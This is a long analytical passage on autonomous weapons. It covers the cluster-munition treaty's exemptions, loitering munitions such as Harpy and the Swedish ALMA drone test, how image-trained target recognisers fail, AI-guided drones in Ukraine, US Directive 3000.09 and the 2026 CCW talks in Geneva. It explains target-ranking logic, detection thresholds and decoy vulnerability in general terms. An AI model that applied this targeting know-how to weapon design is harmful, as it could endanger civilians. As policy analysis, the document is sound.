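The opening words of Article 2(2)(c) may set a further requirement. They say that a munition has the five characteristics "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". According to UNIDIR, the coalition's negotiators told their members that this tied the list to the weapon's actual effects, so that a munition meeting all five conditions could still be banned if it caused such harm. The words can equally be read as only explaining why the list exists. Canada's statute, as published by its Department of Justice, supports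 the second reading. It repeats the five conditions but leaves out the opening words, so a shell that meets the conditions is exempt there whatever it does in use. Reports of duds and wrong targets from Ukraine could therefore one day put a permitted shell under the ban if the coalition's reading is right, but not if Canada's is.

### Accuracy, errors and human approval

The treaty sets no accuracy standard for the carrier. It bans the CBU-105, which has a wind-correcting tail kit and which Jenzen-Jones considers the most precisely delivered of the five weapons he assessed. It allows SMArt and BONUS shells, which are unguided.

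The treaty also does not limit how often a weapon may fire at the wrong thing. It requires a submunition to be "designed to" detect and engage a single target, so the test is how the weapon was designed, not how it performs. SADARM passes, although its submunitions often failed in the Army's 1998 trial. American export law sets a maximum dud rate but no condition about sensors, and it does not limit firing at the wrong thing either.

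Human approval of the shot makes no difference under the five conditions either, but a weapon whose submunitions had no sensors would lose the exemption. Detecting a target and firing at it automatically therefore count in a weapon's favour. That made sense in 2008, because a submunition that doesn't fire over an empty road is a clear improvement on the alternative at the time, a bomblet that explodes wherever it lands.

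MacKay's draft required each submunition to engage its target "within a pre-defined area", but the final text omitted those words. The ICRC now wants a similar limit on automatic weapons in general.

Campaigners count the American order for Israeli-made shells as production of cluster munitions, although each shell carries nine submunitions, which is within the convention's limit. The submunitions burst into tungsten fragments over an area instead of each detecting and attacking one object, so the shell fails the single-target condition even if its electronics work perfectly.

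### Who belongs to the treaty

The convention has 112 states parties, and another 12 countries have signed without ratifying. Vanuatu joined in September 2025. Lithuania left on 6 March that year, the first country to withdraw, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Members may own SMArt and BONUS, so Lithuania could have bought either without leaving. Leaving gave it the right to acquire weapons that fail the convention's test, including old-fashioned bomblets.

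Germany, France and Sweden, whose companies make the two permitted shells still in production, are members of the convention. The United States and Russia made the two banned weapons in the table, but the treaty does not legally require either country to give them up because neither is a member. It did contribute to the political trouble over sales of the CBU-105.

At a review conference in Laos from 14 to 18 September 2026, members adopted a political declaration and a plan of 43 actions for the next five years. VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted* reports that Timor-Leste signed a declaration of intent to join the convention.

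Days earlier, the Cluster Munition Coalition had published its Monitor for 2026, which Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) summarises. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 946 in attacks and 117 from leftover munitions. Of these casualties, 927 were in Ukraine. Eighteen countries outside the convention still produce the weapons or reserve the right to. The Monitor found no confirmed use by any member, while Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. They were also used in May 2026 in northern Mali, which is a member, but Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) says that nobody could confirm who used them.

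These casualty figures probably leave out people killed or injured by SMArt and BONUS, because the Monitor tracks compliance with the convention, which does not class either shell as a cluster munition. For example, if a BONUS submunition misidentified a Ukrainian lorry as a military vehicle and hit it, the figures would probably not include the driver.

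## Harpy and the Swedish ALMA test: munitions that find their own targets

A BONUS submunition searches for about four seconds within a circle 100 metres in radius. A loitering munition, a flying weapon that stays over an area until it finds a target, can search for much longer and over a much larger area. The classic example is Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes it as able to detect and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch.

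A radar signal is an unusually clear target profile. Each type of radar sends out pulses with its own combination of frequency, length and interval, which a weapon can measure and compare with a stored list. Lorries and sun-baked rocks, the objects most likely to confuse an infrared sensor, emit no such pulses, so they do not trigger a radar-seeking weapon. An engineer can also read the list to see which transmitters the weapon will attack.

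The weapon also receives a stronger signal than the radar does. A radar detects its own echo, which weakens with the fourth power of distance because the energy spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. The pulse makes only one trip to a weapon homing in on the radar, so it weakens with the square of distance. At twice the distance, the echo is 16 times weaker, but the signal reaching the weapon is only four times weaker. A small receiver can therefore detect a radar from very far away.

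The profile can still lead to mistakes because it describes a type of radar and, like the profiles in SMArt and BONUS, does not show whose it is. Airports, ships and weather services also use radars, and the weapon will ignore them only if their signals differ enough from those on its list. The signal also does not show whether people are near the antenna. If the radar stops transmitting, the weapon has no signal to match, so the designer must decide in advance whether it keeps searching or flies to where it last received the signal.

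Most military vehicles don't transmit such a distinctive signal, so a loitering munition needs a camera and image-recognition software to find them.

### The January 2026 demonstration

BAE Systems Bofors, the Swedish partner in BONUS, demonstrated such a munition, the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA), in January 2026 at its three-day Winter Demo in Karlskoga. Its recognition software came from Scaleout Systems, which researchers from Uppsala University founded in 2018.

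A small drone flew over a snow-covered range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The drone did all the computing on board. People had drawn the map and set the limits of the mission, and one of them pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by to take over but never did.

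Scaleout gives its drone's speed as 20 metres per second, so the drone covers 4 kilometres in 200 seconds of searching. If its camera viewed a strip 100 metres wide (an assumed figure), it searched 40 hectares, more than 12 times the search area of one BONUS submunition. Whoever sets the search area for such a weapon has to know much more about the people and objects inside that area.

### From a picture to a strike

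Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action*, published in February 2026, explains the software through a strike demonstration in Karlskoga at −18 °C. Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate test from the January flight. The targets also differ. Scaleout lists a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, but no engineering vehicle. The software was probably much the same, but the paper's figures may not describe the January flight exactly.

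The drone's camera feeds YOLOv8 Nano, a small image-detection model that draws a box around each object it recognises and labels it with a class, such as "radar vehicle", and a confidence score. The model runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, an Nvidia computer board that hobbyists can buy. Processing an image takes about 30 milliseconds, during which the drone moves 60 centimetres.

The software then converts the box into a position on the ground. The drone has no depth sensor, so the software estimates distance from the known size of each kind of target, since a vehicle fills fewer pixels the farther away it is. The estimate from one picture is off by 0.5 to 5 per cent. If that is a percentage of the distance, the error is 1 to 10 metres for a target 200 metres away. By averaging the estimates from many pictures and giving more weight to confident detections, the software came within 1 to 2 metres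 of the true position.

Averaging reduces random jitter but cannot correct for a misidentified object. If the detector mistakes a 5-metre van for a 10-metre missile launcher, it will place the van at twice its real distance in every picture. A good consistency check might catch this, because the van's calculated position would move towards the drone as the drone approached. Scaleout mentions filtering the estimates but does not explain what the filter rejects.

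A searching shell's submunition fires at the first thing that matches. Scaleout's software instead keeps a list of everything it has found and ranks the entries with a weighted formula, which users can adjust for each mission. Scaleout does not give the formula. A simple version, with invented numbers, would multiply the value that people assign to a class by the detector's confidence:

| Detector's classification | Value set by people | Confidence | Score |
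|---|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicle | 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Armoured engineering vehicle | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| Lorry | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |

With these numbers the drone would attack the supposed radar vehicle, although if the confidence score is a true probability, there is a 40 per cent chance that the target is something else. If the drone ignored everything below 80 per cent, it would attack the engineering vehicle instead. The people who set the values and the threshold therefore do much of the target selection before take-off. When they assign a high value to one class, the drone also needs less evidence before it attacks something in that class.

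If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the target's last known position while the detector keeps searching. Once the detector finds a target again with enough confidence, the drone steers towards it, correcting its course 30 to 50 times a second. This makes the drone harder to evade, but it may steer towards a different vehicle of the same class that has parked there in the meantime.

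### What one run on snow can show

The January flight shows that a small drone can search for, classify, rank and strike targets using only its own computer. This is an advance on 2017, when SIPRI found that machine learning was used for target recognition only in experiments.

The test gives almost no information about reliability. A system that fails 19 times in 20 can still succeed on a single attempt, and the published accounts do not say how many rehearsals or failed runs came before this one. They also do not mention any civilian vehicles on the range. If there were none, the test, like the BONUS trial of 2002, gave the weapon no opportunity to make the worst kind of mistake, which is attacking a civilian vehicle.

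Snow may have made the task easier, because a dark vehicle stands out against it and there is little clutter. But Scaleout reports in its February account that low contrast and heavy fog made detection difficult. Either way, a good result in those conditions is weak evidence that the system would perform well in a village in summer.

The main military reason for building such a weapon is that it can keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but the flight did not test this either. According to TechRadar, the drone stayed connected throughout. A test for the Swedish Air Force in June did cut a connection, but to a computer on the ground, which kept analysing images and sent its records when the link came back.

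A pilot watched the January run and could intervene, so it took place under operator supervision. The pilot had nothing to correct, which makes it hard to judge how good that supervision was. The Patriot crews of 2003 also looked like an adequate safeguard until the computer made a mistake.

BAE Systems has said less about the strike than its supplier has. TechRadar notes that the Bofors release on the Winter Demo does not mention it. In BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), the group's technology director, Robert Merryweather, imagines a team of drones that finds a target, plans the strike and then stops, because a person has to make the next decision. The drone in Karlskoga attacked without stopping for that decision, but the same software could be set up to stop, since Scaleout built the search and the attack as modules that an army can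 use separately. Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* still called ALMA a concept in April 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports no procurement order.

Other companies have staged similar events. In a closed test in California, a system from the start-up Scout AI located a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone, according to TechSpot. The system used far larger models than Scaleout's, including one with more than 100 billion parameters that planned the mission and passed tasks to smaller ones. The doubts about the Swedish test also apply to this one.

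### How a trained recogniser fails

An engineer can largely predict the mistakes a fixed target profile will cause. If BONUS accepts objects within certain limits of heat, height and width, it will treat a lorry within those limits as a target. A trained detector has no such limits, so its developers have to test it to learn how it will respond to something unlike its training images.

Unfamiliar surroundings are the most common problem. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, told Ars Technica that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city, according to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*. His company's February account also lists Arctic conditions, camouflage and new kinds of target as things that degrade a model. A drone without a link cannot get outside help with any of these. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, points out in Defense News'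 *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that a strike would rest only on data stored on board.

Recognition is even harder at a distance. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small piloted attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). At that distance, a camera with a 90-degree field of view takes in a scene 1,000 metres wide. If the image is 1,280 pixels across, a tank 7 metres long and a civilian lorry of the same length each cover about 9 pixels. The drone has to fly closer to tell them apart, which leaves less time to break off the attack.

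A trained detector can also give a wrong answer a high score. The score reflects how closely a picture resembles the examples of one class compared with the other classes the detector has learned. If the training pictures included no combine harvesters, the detector may put a harvester in the most similar class it has and give it a high score. A person might say they don't recognize the object, but many detectors have no way to report that.

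The longer a munition searches, the more chances its detector has to report a target that isn't there. A detector that processes 30 pictures a second for 200 seconds examines 6,000 of them. If it reports a false target in one picture out of 10,000, the chance of at least one false detection during the search is about 45 per cent (1 − 0.9999^6,000). Random errors are easy to filter out by requiring several detections in a row. But if the detector misclassifies a shed as a missile launcher in one picture, it will probably do the same in the next, so 30 wrong detections in a second are hardly better evidence than one.

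To fool a munition that uses a fixed target profile, a decoy has to reproduce the readings in the profile, so an engineer can calculate whether a given decoy will work. With a trained detector, engineers can only find out by testing the decoy, and the detector may also mistake an object that nobody built as a decoy for a target.

Developers can fix many of these faults by retraining the model, and Scaleout's main product does this quickly. Ground stations train the model on what their own units have seen and share only the changes to it. The software merges these changes into a common version and sends it to every unit. Hellander wants to release several new versions during a day or an operation, which would help a unit that encounters a new kind of camouflage that day.

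But every new version is in effect a new target profile, and test results for the old one no longer fully apply. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a detector makes a given mistake less than 1 per cent of the time takes about 300 trials without one (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Developers can replay recorded pictures fast enough to do this several times a day, but the recordings come from places that the units have already seen. A mislabelled batch from one battalion could also spread to all the others. Scaleout evidently takes that risk seriously, since its *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* lists a record of every model version and tools for simulating poisoned training data. After an accident, such a record would show which version was flying, but not why it attacked the wrong target, such as a bus.

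### Lock-on and selection in Ukraine

Reports from Ukraine use "AI drone" for several different abilities. Some drones find their way without satellite signals by comparing camera pictures with stored images of the terrain. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) traces this method to American Tomahawk cruise missiles of the 1980s. Other drones can lock on, meaning that a person picks a target on a video screen and the software steers the last stretch, even if the link to the operator breaks. Neither ability is automatic target engagement, which requires the software to pick the target.

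Lock-on is by far the more common. Until recently, it was the only use of machine vision at scale, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that fielded systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own.

Even lock-on has been unreliable. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Presumably a person had chosen the right target and the tracking failed. The Institute for the Study of War also quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who, after almost two years of tests, still called the technology "raw" in May 2025 and said it struggled to follow moving targets. Both armies turned to drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which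 an enemy cannot jam.

Makers report much better results. Auterion claims a 100 per cent hit rate in tests of its guidance computer, Skynode S, according to The Decoder. Even ten hits out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of about 74 per cent. The hit rate also measures only whether the drone reaches the target a person has set, so it cannot be used to estimate how often software would choose the wrong one.

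### Claims that the machine chose

In June 2026, a report described a lethal test near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, around the middle of 2024. Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their communications, searched with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the story to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine does not field such systems. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has made that position harder to maintain by acknowledging tests in Crimea of systems that select targets independently.

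The Russian V2U drone is better documented because Ukraine has captured several. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described its key feature as the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone had a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a camera, a rangefinder and a single GPS receiver. An operator could also fly it by video through its mobile-phone modem, which had a Ukrainian SIM card.

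The modem makes it hard to tell whether the software or an operator chose a target. On 24 May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and dived at cars and people in its market. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, for this account. The attack is no evidence about the software if an operator picked the market through the modem. If the software picked it, either it made the kind of error that people most fear from such weapons or its developers had trained it to attack such places. Calibre Defence adds that armoured vehicles and howitzers are fairly easy to recognise, but both armies often drive civilian vehicles to the front. A drone could hardly tell those from a villager's car unless it detected soldiers getting in.

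In September 2025 Beskrestnov reported that he had examined a third captured V2U without a modem or any other communication channel, according to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026). Nobody could have approved the final dive of such a drone. But the lack of a communication channel does not prove that the software chose the target, because the drone may have been flying to a fixed point, as many cruise missiles do. Proving that would require evidence from the software itself.

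Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in May 2025, or about 900 to 1,500 a month. Complete records of that many flights would be enough to estimate the hit rate well and the rate of wrong attacks roughly. But Ukrainian investigators mainly see the drones that crash or hit something, and the Russian developers have strong reasons not to share data on the rest. There is similar uncertainty about the MS001, a version of the Shahed long-range attack drone. A Ukrainian major general says it identifies targets by itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*.

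Ukraine's Hornet, a 6,000-dollar drone with a range of more than 100 kilometres, may be the most heavily used weapon of this type. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, says that Ukraine can send hundreds towards a rough area and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them (reported in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). By his description, the software selects the targets. But Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* calls the Hornet only partly piloted by AI and describes a video from April 2026 in which a red square marks a truck as a potential target. If the unit saw that picture during the flight, a person may have approved the strike.

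Brown says the Hornet's developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, which should make it good at recognising tanks. But its recent attacks have been on supply vehicles, and telling a military lorry from a civilian one is the task SMArt and BONUS do worst.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

The evidence for machine selection is strongest in a drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. According to Meduza, the drone was one of about six Russian Molniya drones flying together, none of which was transmitting. They carried cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The drone's computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could look at the terrain images it used for navigation and at code showing the kinds of target it had learned to recognise. New York Times reporters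 photographed the same type of computer in two other wrecks.

The findings come from one side in the war, and the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Still, code that lists target types is much better evidence than a missing antenna. Investigators were also lucky to find it, since an encrypted computer would have left them with very little. Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny.

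The investigators believe an operator sent the drone to this particular petrol station, where the software was to pick the exact point to hit. The Insider reports that the drone's developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there.

The recogniser may therefore have made no mistake. The drone missed because of its steering, and people died because somebody had sent it to a petrol station in a city. A better recogniser would not have saved them, and a drone that steered well enough to reach the propane tanks might have killed more people. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. No human was in the loop during the last seconds of the flight, but a person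 had chosen the place and the type of object, and those choices largely determined who was in danger.

### Trained recognition in cluster munitions

The published descriptions of SMArt, BONUS, the Skeet and the Russian SPBE list infrared, radar and laser sensors. None describes a recogniser trained on images, though SMArt's software is secret.

Ukraine's carrier drones come closest to the combination. In May 2025 a Ukrainian start-up reported the first autonomous missions of its GOGOL-M, which carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres. Fedorov announced a carrier of this kind that finds and strikes targets by itself, but the Institute for the Study of War said it was unclear how autonomous the drone really was. Such a carrier is more like an aircraft than a cluster munition when it returns for another mission, but it can return only from within 100 kilometres and is lost on longer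 flights.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions would not rule out a shell with image-guided submunitions. None of its five conditions for exemption concerns how a submunition recognises a target, so a shell carrying up to nine could qualify. The owner could then retrain the recogniser overnight, changing what the shell attacks without affecting its status under the treaty.

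## US Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks: how rules treat these weapons

The Convention on Cluster Munitions has no rule on how a weapon recognises its target, but two other texts address this directly. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, binds only the American armed forces. The other text comes from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Governments adopted the Geneva text by consensus in September 2026, but it does not yet bind any of them.

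### Which version of the directive applies

The version of Directive 3000.09 in force is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from November 2012. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no update had appeared by early December, so the rules described below are those of 2023. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by the same date, so part of American policy may have changed without the public knowing.

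The memorandum tells agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllable" means that people can monitor the system and take corrective action. A week later Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how it would protect soldiers and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. The memorandum doesn't require any of those changes, but a 90-day deadline leaves little time to work out how to avoid them.

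### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does after activating them. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, including when the weapon malfunctions.

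A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank potential targets, choose when to fire, and steer the final part of the flight, as long as a person chose the target. For example, a drone that locks on to a tank its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous.

This category also includes homing munitions that find their target only after launch, if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the sensor switches on. Such a munition may be unable to tell the chosen tank from any other, so the crew has to rely on its knowledge of the area. A shell that searches for its target arguably qualifies when gunners fire it at a column that a drone is watching. If they fire the same shell at a wood where they suspect there are tanks, it counts as autonomous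 because no operator has selected a target.

The directive is unclear about how specific a "specific group" must be. Three tanks beside a barn would qualify, but all of a brigade's armoured vehicles spread over 20 kilometres probably would not, since the weapon would be choosing among them in places nobody had looked at. Just Security argued in July 2026 that the directive needs tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, partly because the present ones may not work for different kinds of target group.

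The directive does not cover mines or unguided munitions. A BONUS shell could be considered unguided because nothing steers it, although its submunitions select their own targets.

CSIS sees a larger gap in the definition, which people apply to the drone or missile although the software directing it may choose the target. For example, command software might pick a vehicle from sensor data and order a howitzer to fire an ordinary shell at it without a person reviewing the order. No person would have selected the target, even though the shell has no sensors. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software agent that can select and engage targets once activated. That would close the gap, but CSIS would also include any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. An agent that only sorts reconnaissance pictures might then fall under the same rules as a missile.

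### Who has to approve what

Under the directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. The weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures. It must also finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

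Autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The head of research joins them for the first review and the head of acquisition for the second. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the separate legal review.

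Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they engage objects, not people, to defend crewed vehicles or sites locally against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave almost no time to react or send more threats at once than people could handle. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against objects have been exempt since 2012, and the 2023 version added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

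The exemption in Directive 3000.09 removes only the requirement that senior officials review a weapon before anyone builds or fields it. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the standard of human judgement still applies to them.

Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy and was an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive does not forbid any kind of autonomous weapon, so its effect depends on how strictly a few officials apply it.

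Other Pentagon guidance has moved towards more automation. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new edition of the American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. The doctrine foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". When asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Trophy selects and strikes targets autonomously on American tanks, so the official's statement is true only if Trophy's computer does not count as AI, although Rafael now advertises AI in Trophy.

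### "Identify, select, and engage"

In Geneva, the CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS) worked for three years on a shared draft. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon has to perform all three tasks to qualify, so a missile that only flies to a tank identified by a person does not fit the description.

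The draft also specified that setting a target's parameters in advance does not exclude a weapon from the description. Without that sentence, a manufacturer could have argued that a person had already selected the target by loading a profile for tanks. Most weapons, even fully autonomous ones, could then have been left out, since someone always sets the profile. Another clause, however, left room for governments to exclude certain types of system later.

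The delegates had not finished by the evening of 4 September 2026, so the Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed to "stop the clock". They adopted the final report in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date is the 4th. Before adjourning, he read out how the group understood the new description, and a United Nations transcript records his words.

He said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so a system's intended purpose and main function do not matter. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on either. He said negotiators had added the phrase "specific group of targets" to separate human choices from the machine's. It means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people set only a category and the system finds the objects within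 it, the system remains an autonomous weapon.

The American directive and the Geneva wording are similar, but the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is *intended* to engage, while the Geneva wording applies to a weapon based on what it is *capable* of. South Korea's Super aEgis II turret, to which the maker added a password lock, shows the difference. The Geneva wording covers the turret if the automatic mode is still in its software, even if every buyer keeps it locked. Under the directive, the turret could count as semi-autonomous if its only usable mode requires an operator to pick the target.

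### What happened to human judgement and control

In the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was necessary to ensure that a weapon's use and effects complied with international law. Under the draft, states should achieve this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, and that people can deactivate it in time or that it destroys or disables itself. They should also keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

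Human Rights Watch reports that the final text still affirms that the law requires human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and some other states weakened the provisions around it. The main changes are these:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law that human control must serve | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Only humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch; "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the Chair |
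| Ethics | States should ensure due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Stages of a weapon's life | Design, development and use | References to design and development removed, though some measures still apply at various stages |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not named | Not named; references to them removed |

The last row looks odd because the December draft did not contain those four words. Negotiators must have added them in 2026 and then removed them. The Chair told a later meeting that people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requires some knowledge of how often the weapon fails, but the text sets no standard for the failure rate.

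Removing the references to design and development matters more for searching munitions than for most weapons. The size limits that engineers set in a BONUS submunition determine whether it will accept a lorry as a target, and gunners cannot change them. States can still comply with the rules by firing the shell only where there are no lorries, but the text no longer includes an instruction to consider the rules when setting the limits.

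IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the two governments also forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Taken literally, the requirement would have been workable for the Swedish ALMA drone, which searched for about 200 seconds with a pilot watching, but impossible for a tank facing a grenade fired from 150 metres. A rule requiring review whenever the flight time allowed it would have covered ALMA and still let the tank defend itself.

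### Who wants what

The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules and say that existing law is enough. In September, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. He accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce humanitarian harm. A searching shell that replaces dozens of ordinary ones may do so, depending on where the gunners fire it.

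Israel also opposes a binding treaty and considers existing humanitarian law sufficient. Israeli companies make Trophy, Iron Fist and Harpy, so a broad definition of autonomous weapons would affect Israel's exports more than those of most countries.

Türkiye joined the consensus, but its delegate read out a long list of reservations before the adoption. Türkiye holds that the text creates no new legal obligations and that its references to control do not require constant direct human control in every phase of use. It also holds that the text's limits do not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously for self-protection within parameters that a person has authorised. The delegate also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Türkiye noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks,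 so it reads each "must" in the text as referring only to duties it already has.

Campaigners count more than 120 states that want binding rules, but fewer have committed to negotiating on the basis of the Geneva text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted just over 70 in August, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 after the September session. Of those 76, 70 are parties to the CCW. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the Dutch foreign minister's figure of 128 states behind the consensus, of which the 70 would be about 55 per cent. The CCW decides by consensus, so such a majority can apply pressure but cannot adopt anything on its own.

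Austria, one of the states pressing for a treaty, complained in September that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Its delegate warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disagreements. China asked for a next mandate that everyone could accept, and the United Kingdom asked for one that preserved the consensus.

The ICRC wants states to negotiate a treaty in 2027. It considers the text under discussion at the end of August a sufficient basis, but would add two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target human beings directly. The other would limit all other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and incoming missiles.

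The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature is stricter than existing law, under which a farmer's lorry is a lawful target while it carries ammunition. Under the proposal, a person could still attack that lorry, but an autonomous weapon could not. This would keep autonomous weapons out of the cases that depend most on knowing what people are doing with a vehicle.

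The CCW's review conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, agreed on a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. This goes further than the previous mandate, under which the experts only formulated elements of an instrument. It falls short of what Austria and the ICRC wanted, because the talks may end in a political declaration or, if one party refuses to agree, without an agreement. Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it.

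### Five weapons under three sets of rules

The table classifies five weapons from the earlier cases under the American directive, the Geneva description as the Chair read it, and the ICRC's two proposed rules. The directive would apply to the foreign weapons only if American forces developed or bought them. The classifications are inferences from the wording, not official decisions.

| Weapon | US directive | Geneva description | ICRC proposal |
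|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy | Operator-supervised; exempt from senior review | Covered | Permitted, since rockets and missiles are military by nature |
| BONUS | Semi-autonomous if fired at vehicles that people have found; otherwise autonomous, with senior review | Covered | Permitted against tanks, but only where no civilian vehicle could match the profile |
| CBU-105 | Same as BONUS | Covered | Same as BONUS, over a larger area |
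| Harpy | Autonomous; senior review | Covered | Permitted against military radars, not against civilian ones in military use |
| ALMA, as flown in January 2026 | Operator-supervised but not defensive; senior review | Covered | Permitted against armoured vehicles; banned if set to attack people |

Trophy's exemption depends on what "supervised" means. The crew can switch the system off to prevent the next shot, but usually cannot stop the current one. If supervision means being able to stop the engagement under way, Trophy does not meet the definition when defending against a grenade and would need senior review. If it means being able to shut down a system that keeps misfiring, Trophy qualifies. The second reading better fits the directive's mention of malfunctions and "unacceptable" damage. The first would also exclude the systems that officials presumably wrote the exemption for.

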